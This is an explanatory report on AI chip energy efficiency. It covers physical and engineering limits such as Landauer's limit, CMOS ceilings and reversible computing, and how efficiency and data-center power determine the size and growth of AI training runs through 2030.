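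The index is calculated rather than measured, and it doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The estimate of 4.6 would still hold if every chip fell short by the same factor, but newer chips may fall further short because their software has had less time to mature.

How the GB300 compares with the H200 depends heavily on the measure. The last three rows come from NVIDIA, which sells both chips. Two use AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions (NVIDIA calls them production-style). The other uses a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that measures how many coding agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power.

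| Measure | GB300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity per chip | 2 times |
| Peak FP8 speed per chip | 2.5 times |
| Peak FP8 speed per rated watt | 1.3 times |
| Epoch's agent index per chip | 8 times |
| Epoch's agent index per rated watt | 4 times |
| Agents per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis) | up to 20 times |
| Throughput per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro (AgentX) | up to 15 times |
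| Throughput per megawatt, Kimi K3 (AgentX) | up to 80 times |

None of the single-chip specifications accounts for a factor of 8, let alone 80. Much of the difference probably comes from the links between chips. The GB300 rack connects 72 chips closely enough to share one model, while the H200 server connects only eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 trillion bytes even at 4 bits each. Eight H200s hold 1.1 trillion bytes, so the model must be spread across several servers with slower connections between them. A full GB300 rack holds about 20 trillion bytes.

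The largest ratios are also "up to" figures, and they depend on the required text speed per user. If the baseline system can barely reach that speed, it can serve very few users at once, so its throughput per megawatt is low and the ratio is large. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. In Epoch's index, a Vera Rubin chip rates 2.2 times as high as a GB300, and the published summary lists no such speed requirement.

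Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and capacity varies substantially between kinds of agents, such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer. It predicts that inference will need more specialized hardware. NVIDIA has announced one such chip, the Rubin CPX. Peak FLOP/s is of little use for choosing between chips like these.

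## How much further efficiency can improve

Efficiency cannot double forever, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Today's best chips use millions of times more than that minimum, but conventional circuits will stop improving long before they reach it. Estimates of how much they could still improve from 2022 levels range from about tenfold to about a thousandfold.

### Landauer's limit

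Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must take up heat of at least

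kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27°C) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing that number directly with a chip's FLOP per joule, since one FLOP flips many bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) offers a rough conversion. An FP8 operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This puts the ceiling at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 7 million times the B200's FP8 efficiency.

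Cooling the chip does not get around the limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and switches using an estimated five times the minimum energy. At that temperature, kT ln 2 is about 72 times smaller than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use about 71 joules of electricity for every joule it removed, which, added to that joule, cancels the saving exactly. Counting a perfect refrigerator's electricity would also cut the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators use several times more electricity than a perfect one.

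### Feynman's estimate

In *The Computing Machines in the Future* (1985), a lecture in Tokyo, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that a transistor of the time used around a billion to ten billion times kT each time it switched, and that a switch made of a few atoms could use about 10¹¹ times less. That would be 0.01 to 0.1 kT, which is below Landauer's limit, so the factor of 10¹¹ applies only to computers that do not erase information.

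For ordinary computers, Feynman gave a smaller factor of "at least 10⁷". At 80 kT per switch, random thermal motion would almost never flip a switch. Feynman put the chance at 10⁻⁴³, but e⁻⁸⁰ is about 10⁻³⁵. Errors would still be very unlikely, because a billion transistors switching ten billion times a second for 30 years would switch only about 10²⁸ times in total.

Koomey and colleagues calculated in 2009 that efficiency had improved 40,000-fold since Feynman's 1985 lecture, and their 2011 paper put the gain at less than five of his eleven orders of magnitude. They probably took the 40,000 from their trend line, since doubling every 1.57 years for 24 years gives the same figure. That left a factor of 2.5 million out of Feynman's 10¹¹, but only 250 out of the 10⁷ available to ordinary computers. If efficiency has since doubled every 2.6 years, it has improved by another factor of about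 90, leaving ordinary computers a factor of about 3.

This comparison is loose, because Feynman counted energy per switch and Koomey counted energy per computation, which also falls when designers use fewer switches per computation. Frank and Edwards (2023) separated the two effects for two supercomputers that each led the TOP500 in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. Frontier (2022) was about 41,600 times as efficient as ASCI Red (1997). Lower energy per switch accounted for a factor of 200, and better architecture for another factor of 208.

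By their figures, switching a bare transistor gate in Frontier takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 1,200 kT, which is only 15 times Feynman's estimate of 80 kT. The wiring and other parts attached to each gate, which Feynman's estimate excludes, multiply that energy by another 30 to 40.

### The limit for conventional chips

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu included the wires in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They added up two costs for each operation:

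energy per FLOP = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × capacitance per meter × wire length × voltage²)

They considered FP4 operations and estimated the range that the best possible chip might reach for each quantity. The table also gives the geometric midpoint of each range and, for the wires, the values for 2037 that follow from the semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap.

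| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Roadmap, 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 | |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | |
| Wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 | |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per meter) | 20–200 | 63 | 200 |
| Length of each wire (nanometers) | 12.5–190 | 49 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1–0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

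The lowest count, 30 transistors, comes from a 4-bit integer multiplier. The researchers trimmed a textbook design from 368 transistors to 300, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle. The highest count allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. An overhead of ten is realistic, since the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

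At the midpoints, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This is lower because a high energy value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total large.

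The paper divides this figure by 16 to convert it to FP16, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 41 to 1,040 times. The paper's summary rounds this to 50 to 1,000.

The assumptions about wires are the weakest part of the estimate. Wire capacitance per meter stayed at about 200 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 edition projects no improvement for another 15 years. If the roadmap's values replace the midpoints, the wires alone use 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per FP4 operation, and the ceiling in FP16 falls to about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, only 11 times the H100's efficiency. The roadmap isn't a physical limit, but reaching 207 times the H100's efficiency would require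 much better wires than the industry expects by 2037.

Frank and Edwards reached a similarly low figure by studying transistors. They found that the roadmap would cut the energy per switch by only about another factor of two, with perhaps a further factor of four possible before thermal noise causes errors. Transistor density will keep rising. If manufacturers used all the added transistors, a 700-watt GPU would draw about 5,600 watts by 2037. If they held the power constant, a 3.18 GHz processor would have to slow to 440 MHz.

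Both estimates leave out main memory. When a program reads from a B200's memory at full speed, the memory uses roughly a quarter of the power. If memory never became more efficient, making everything else 200 times as efficient would raise the chip's overall efficiency less than fourfold on such programs.

### How long the gains could last

If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading chips, a 207-fold gain would take ln 207 / ln 1.4 = 5.33 / 0.336, or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach that ceiling around 2038. The table repeats the calculation for the other ceilings and for the slower doubling time of 2.7 years.

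| Ceiling, relative to the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times (roadmap wires) | 2029 | 2031 |
| 41 times (one standard deviation below) | 2033 | 2036 |
| 207 times (central estimate) | 2038 | 2043 |
| 1,040 times (one standard deviation above) | 2043 | 2049 |

The fivefold uncertainty in the ceiling moves the date by only about five to six years either way, because growth is exponential. Progress would probably slow years before then, as each further gain became harder to find. The B200 came out two years after the H100 and is 1.6 times as efficient in FP16, while growth of 40% a year would have made it almost twice as efficient. Its gain is already closer to the rate in the slower column.

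### Reversible computing

Ho and colleagues assume that a chip turns the energy stored in its wires into heat each time they switch. Feynman blamed this loss on poor engineering. He compared it to filling a tank by pouring water in from the top and emptying it through a valve at the bottom. If the supply rises with the water level, the water never falls far and loses little energy.

The electrical version is to raise the supply voltage gradually. Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V over a time t requires a steady current of CV/t. Flowing through a resistance R, this current produces heat of

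(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

Abruptly charging a capacitance C to a voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, no matter how small the resistance R is. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time of 50RC, the loss is 2% of CV², a twenty-fifth as much. Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns most of the stored energy to the power supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

A circuit can recover the charge in this way only if it still holds the information about which wires are charged, and ordinary logic gates discard it. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1, so an output of 1 leaves three possible input pairs. Feynman described a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs. Two inputs pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so it erases no information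 and Landauer's limit does not apply. In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (*Scientific American*, 1985), Charles Bennett and Landauer found no apparent minimum energy for a logic step.

Reversible chips save energy by running slowly. In Feynman's example, a machine running at a third of the speed uses a third of the energy per operation and a ninth of the power. Three such machines would match the original speed on a third of the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this approach suits AI because its calculations split easily among many chips.

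The electricity savings would not pay for the additional chips at recent prices. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Replacing it with three slower chips at the same price each would cost another $60,000 and save about $2,000 in electricity. Reversible chips would make more sense if they sold for close to their manufacturing cost, or if a data center could not get more power.

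Preliminary simulations by Frank and Edwards suggest that adiabatic switching could make basic logic nearly 400 times as efficient as conventional switching. That figure is for chips that draw about a hundredth of a watt, whereas an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so matching an H100's work would take an enormous area of silicon.

The measured gains are much smaller. Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. This makes it 1.4 times as efficient, a gain equal to about one year's progress at Epoch AI's rate. Before the test, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations predicted savings of 50%.

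Ice River contains only simple circuits, namely adders and shift registers (which pass bits along a chain), and uses a 22-nanometer process, several generations behind the H100's. Vaire worked mostly on the resonator, the circuit that raises and lowers the voltage and recovers the energy. Frank says the chip is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply of this kind. Vaire planned a second chip with better logic. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, the company's long-term goal is an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the efficiency of conventional ones. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes its early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. Energy recovery works on Ice River, but no one has yet shown that it works for fast floating-point arithmetic.

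### Shorter formats and new devices

Commercial chips such as the B200 already compute in FP4, but this does not raise the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated, because that ceiling is for FP4. The B200 has more room to improve in FP4, where it is a factor of 520 below their central estimate, than in FP16, where it is a factor of 130 below.

The gap is larger in FP4 because the researchers assumed that using a quarter of the bits cuts energy use 16-fold, while on the B200 it cuts energy use fourfold. If energy at the limit fell only in proportion to the number of bits, as it typically does for whole arithmetic units, the FP16 ceiling would be about 840 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207. The number format therefore affects the estimated ceiling as much as the uncertainty in the physics does. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per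 joule as the maximum for conventional chips, a figure that holds only for FP4.

Going below FP4 would raise the limit on efficiency, but designers can halve four bits only twice before reaching one bit. By the square law, 2-bit numbers would improve efficiency by a factor of four over FP4, and 1-bit numbers by a factor of 16. A network that uses such coarse numbers may need more operations to give equally good results, which would cancel part of the gain.

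Ho and colleagues also excluded analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and devices that use light or electron spin in place of electric charge. Some of these could escape the limit, since they do not have to charge the same wires. Extropic, an American startup, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a "thermodynamic" computer, which uses random thermal noise to calculate instead of suppressing it. The design suits AI programs that draw random samples from a range of likely answers.

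According to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), the researchers believe the architecture could make certain AI computations up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient. They have only simulated it, and a commercial chip seems years away. The superconducting device is also far from being a processor, since the reported result is for a single memory bit. The conventional limit still applies to chips that data centers can buy today, and the main ways to get closer to it are shorter number formats and fewer transistors and wires per operation.

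## What the trend means for AI training compute

A company that trains a leading AI model keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators busy for months. The training compute, or total number of FLOP, depends on how much power the site can supply, how efficient the chips are and how long they run:

training compute (FLOP) = facility power (watts) ÷ overhead × chip efficiency (FLOP per joule) × utilization × duration (seconds)

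Dividing the facility's power by its overhead factor gives the power available to the chips. Multiplying that by chip efficiency gives the peak speed, multiplying by utilization gives the sustained speed, and multiplying by the duration of training gives the total number of floating-point operations.

Power here means the capacity a site needs at full load, because the efficiency figures for accelerators use rated power. AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. Using average draw with rated efficiency in the formula would underestimate the compute.

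### Overhead

Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs 2.44 watts of capacity for each watt of its GPUs' rated power. The figure is the product of three factors, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4.

| Layer | Factor | What it adds | Watts per 1,000 W of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | | | 1,000 |
| Rest of the server | 1.53 | CPUs, links between chips, storage | 530 |
| Other IT equipment | 1.14 | Switches between servers, management computers | 210 |
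| Building | 1.4 | Cooling, lighting, losses in power conversion | 700 |

The factors multiply because each layer supports everything inside it. The cooling system, for example, removes heat from the switches and CPUs as well as from the GPUs. The GPUs account for 41% of the total.

The server factor comes from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The factor for other IT equipment comes from a reference design for clusters of these racks. Real sites may differ. The building factor is the least certain. It is the average of 1.44, from the Uptime Institute's sample of data centers over 30 megawatts, and 1.35, from SemiAnalysis's figures for AI sites. Engineers call the building factor power usage effectiveness (PUE) and usually quote it as a yearly average, but Epoch uses its value at peak load.

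Epoch's default PUE for large cloud operators such as Google and Amazon is 1.2, which would lower the total overhead to 2.09. Even with no cooling and no power losses in the building, the overhead would still be 1.74.

The H100 needs a different server factor. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch staff wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute, a common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's rated 700 watts. For a large cluster, the paper gives a total of about 1,500 watts per chip, or 2.1 times the rated power.

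That total may leave out much of the cooling. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built, at 139 megawatts of IT power in September 2024, when it had about 100,000 H100s. IT power excludes cooling, so a building factor of 1.4 would bring the total to about 1,950 watts per chip, or 2.8 times the rated power. An overhead of 2.44 is therefore a reasonable middle value for H100s too.

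### A one-gigawatt training run

Suppose a company runs H100s for 100 days at a site with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity.

- Dividing by 2.44 leaves 410 megawatts for the GPUs, enough for about 585,000 H100s.
- At 1.41 trillion FP16 operations per joule, their peak speed is 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- At 40% utilization, they sustain 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

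Relative to its full capacity, the site achieves about 230 billion FLOP per joule, or 16% of the H100's peak efficiency (0.4 ÷ 2.44 = 0.16).

Most large training runs have a utilization of 30% to 40%, according to EPRI's paper, which finds no clear trend over time. Estimates for GPT-4 fit that range. OpenAI probably trained it on 25,000 A100s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and reportedly ran them for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed for 95 days, those chips would have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimated training compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 31%.

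xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps over 120 days, which implies at most 39%. These are weak checks, because Epoch may have estimated the compute from the number of chips and an assumed utilization in the first place. At 30%, the one-gigawatt run would yield 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 2.0 × 10²⁷.

Newer chips and shorter formats raise the total. The table keeps the power, duration, overhead and utilization the same.

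| Chip and format | Efficiency (trillion FLOP per joule) | FLOP in 100 days on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.41 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| B200, FP16 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| H100, FP8 | 2.8 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| B200, FP8 | 4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

The FP8 rows are optimistic. NVIDIA and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have both trained models at least partly in FP8, but EPRI doubts that switching to it will double efficiency in practice, because shorter numbers could reduce training accuracy or utilization.

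Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, can be used to check the B200 figure. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put its IT power at 1,246 megawatts and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At 40% utilization, that capacity would perform 5.0 × 10²⁷ FP16 operations in 100 days. With a building factor of 1.4, the site would need 1.74 GW in total, which gives 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP per gigawatt, about 10% less than the formula gives for B200s. No single training run is likely to use the whole site, because Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor also use it.

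The Cray-1 could not have powered even a much smaller run. Recent leading language models take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Finishing in 100 days requires a sustained 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At the Cray-1's peak efficiency of 1,391 FLOP per joule, this would take

1.16 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1,391 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁵ watts

Together, 72 billion Cray-1s would draw more than 6,000 times the generating capacity of the United States, which is about 1,300 GW. This figure assumes that every machine runs at peak speed and excludes the cooling plant. Under the same assumptions, H100s would need 8.2 megawatts to do the same work, about a billionth as much. With overhead and 40% utilization, they would need 50 megawatts. Part of the billionfold gain comes from the H100's use of shorter FP16 numbers.

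### Where the growth came from

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 AI computing clusters that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in FP16 when they opened.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 speed | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
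| Power capacity, including cooling | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |

The growth factors of power and efficiency should multiply to 2.5, but 2.0 × 1.34 is 2.68. Rounding explains much of the difference. The paper also gives a doubling time of 13 months for power, which is a factor of 1.9 a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 is 2.55. The power figures are also rough, because the researchers estimated a site's power from the number and type of chips when the operator had not reported it. Reported and estimated values can scatter differently around the trend.

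On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounted for about 30% of the growth in speed and power for about 70%. The efficiency gains came almost entirely from new chips, since the buildings' PUE was already close to 1 in the researchers' model and improved by less than 5% a year. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and efficiency by 1.34, because each new generation of chips also draws more power, about 19% more per chip each year.

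The dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because many companies publish little about their machines. Including a few large unreported systems could change the growth rates, though probably not enough to make efficiency the larger factor.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, and two things account for most of the gap. Companies' own machines grew faster than publicly owned ones, by about 3.0 times a year when Pilz and colleagues counted each chip in its fastest format from FP32 to 8-bit. Training runs also became about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied, these give 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2 times a year, the rate that an earlier study by Sevilla and Roldán found for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.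 The 5-times rate covers only language models and starts in 2020.

If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year and training compute by a factor of 5, efficiency supplies

ln 1.34 ÷ ln 5 = 18% to ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 21%

of the growth, or about a fifth. Estimates of the growth in run length range from 26% a year for notable models in general to about 50% for leading ones, which would supply another 14% to 25%. The remaining 54% to 68% came mostly from more power and partly from shorter number formats, which a trend in FP16 efficiency does not count.

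EPRI uses the same relationship to calculate the growth in the power of a training run:

4 (compute) ÷ 1.26 (duration) ÷ 1.4 (efficiency) = 2.27 times a year

Observed power grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year over the past 15 years, or 2.2 a year since 2018. The calculated and observed values differ slightly because they come from different sets of models.

AI companies have thus grown their machines in almost the opposite way to supercomputer builders of the past 50 years. From the Cray-1 to LineShine, three quarters of the doublings in speed came from better efficiency. AI companies started with small machines and had the money to build much larger ones, so their power use could double every year. LineShine uses 42 megawatts, about a thirtieth of Colossus 2's IT power.

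### Power use in 2026

The record for the largest AI data center has kept rising since Pilz and colleagues' data ended. Epoch AI finds that the highest IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

| Date | Largest site | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 |
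| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 |
| Late November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

Epoch AI estimates most of these figures from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top sites is uncertain. In early November, the ranking put New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2.

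The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Power has doubled every 10 months, and reciprocals of doubling times add, so efficiency has doubled about every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 ≈ 1/23). Power therefore accounted for 70% of the growth in capacity and efficiency for 30%, the same split as in Pilz and colleagues' data.

Efficiency's share of the growth in computing capacity varies from case to case. Between September 2024 and November 2026, the capacity of SpaceXAI's largest site rose almost 15-fold and its IT power ninefold. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.65 and accounted for only 19% of the growth.

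Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, roughly New York State's peak demand. Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power and by an overhead factor of 2.5, so the chips themselves account for about 12 GW. Epoch assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, and leaves out smaller manufacturers. The 99 sites in its database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, so at least a third of the chips are probably elsewhere.

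Only about a third of this power goes to training, and the rest is split about equally between experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI. A final training run accounts for less than a quarter of a company's spending on research computing in the three cases Ostrovsky shows (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), because companies run many experiments first.

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under current policies, as Asianet Newsable reported. The agency estimated their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours. It attributes roughly three quarters of the increase, or 386 terawatt-hours, to AI, which averages 44 GW over a year. If AI sites keep drawing 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, they would need 55 to 73 GW more capacity than in 2025.

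This roughly fits the EPRI paper's projection of more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030. Both imply that total AI power will grow about 30% a year from the 30 GW at the end of 2025, but the power of the largest training runs has been doubling every year. If both growth rates held, each of the largest runs would take a rapidly growing share of the world's AI power.

### Whether power will limit training

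According to EPRI, the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI assumed that compute keeps growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 1.52. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from FP16 to 8-bit training within five years. EPRI expected run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, more slowly than before.

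Drawing random values from these ranges gave annual power growth by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9, with a median of 2.6. Starting from a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, power would reach 4.1 GW by the start of 2030 if it grew 2.2 times a year, and 16.4 GW if it grew 2.9 times a year.

A company can halve the power a training run needs by taking twice as long to do the same arithmetic. But chips and training methods improve so fast that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished at the same time. Competition pushes companies towards much shorter runs. Many recent runs lasted about 100 days, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 200 days by 2030. If runs cannot get much longer, either power must grow faster to keep training compute on trend, or training compute will grow more slowly.

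The paper does not model whether utilities can supply this much power. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated a similar trend and projected that by June 2030 a single system would use 9 GW and contain two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion. They expected that companies could get the chips and perhaps the money, but considered power the main constraint because no existing industrial site uses 9 GW.

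The grid often delays new US sites. The typical new power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 but 55 months more recently, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Grid operators have to study how each new plant or large customer would change the flow of power before connecting it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. The IEA also lists slow grid connections among the limits on growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, and expects some planned data centers never to open.

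Ostrovsky, who also writes for Epoch AI, argues that American companies will probably get the power they need, because energy costs little compared with chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures support this. They put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. That $3,000 covers only the chip's own 700 watts, but multiplying it by the overhead of 2.44 gives about $7,300, still about a quarter of the chip's price.

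Chips make up about half of the capital cost of an AI data center, according to EPRI, so each H100 comes with another $30,000 or so of servers, networks and buildings. The five-year total, including electricity, is then about $67,000. If the price of electricity doubled, the total would rise by only 11%. A company that has decided to buy the chips would pay the increase rather than leave them idle.

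Developers can pay to avoid some of the wait for a grid connection. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days by installing gas turbines, though the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, less than half the wait for a grid connection. The two-year figure may be slightly low because Epoch AI dates each construction milestone to the earliest point the site could be expected to have reached it.

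Data centers could also use spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, American grids could supply another 76 GW if data centers reduced their load during these peaks enough to cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of 22 hours of complete shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report that estimates roughly 100 GW is available without new plants or lines. The two figures may well come from the same research and assume different amounts of shutdown.

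Training is poorly suited to cutting power use at peak times, since a run needs steady power for months. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be cutting back at those times if it were easy.

A company can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google has done by training its Gemini models across data centers in different metropolitan areas. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first (*AI energy use*). Spreading a run out makes it easier to find power but harder to keep the chips synchronized, and it doesn't reduce the total power the run needs.

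The planned sites suggest that power will slow growth before stopping it. The largest site in Epoch's data for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power expected that May. Growing from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts to that level would mean doubling about every 20 months, half the recent pace. Epoch lists only projects already under construction, but a gigawatt site opening in early 2028 would normally have to be under construction by now. Expansions of existing sites could still speed up growth.

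At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Fairwater would need 2.7 to 3.2 GW in total, more than the 1 to 2 GW forecast for a training run in 2028. Reaching the 4 GW forecast for 2030 would require a somewhat larger site or two sites working together, which looks feasible. The top of the range, 16 GW, is more than twice the output of the largest American power plant (about 7 GW) and looks very unlikely by 2030.

### Whether efficiency gains lead to larger runs

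A company that replaces H100s with B200s can train the same model with about 63% of the power, or use the same power to do 1.6 times as much training computation. The formula holds in both cases because it only relates power, compute and efficiency. It can't show whether slower chip improvement would have led to more power use or less training compute.

A company's power use seems to depend mainly on its chip budget. EPRI notes that chips deliver about 40% more compute per watt and about 30% more per dollar each year, so the power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips stays roughly constant. A company that spends twice as much on chips therefore needs about twice the power, however efficient the latest generation is. By this reasoning, companies use nearly all of the efficiency gain to get more compute.

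Meta expects to open its Hyperion data center in Louisiana in early 2028. Epoch estimates that it will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s and use about 1,680 megawatts of IT power. That is about 450 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 845 at Colossus 2. Meta could match Colossus 2's capacity with about 670 megawatts, but it plans to use 2.5 times that much. Efficiency accounts for about two thirds of the growth in capacity between the two sites, compared with 20% to 30% historically, though this share depends on estimates for a site that is not yet operating.

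Over the past decade, better training methods have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level each year, EPRI reports, while the compute used for leading models has grown at least fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. After DeepSeek's next model drew wide attention in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced higher spending on AI. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* cites Stargate, a $500 billion data center project led by OpenAI, as evidence that companies respond to efficiency gains by expanding.

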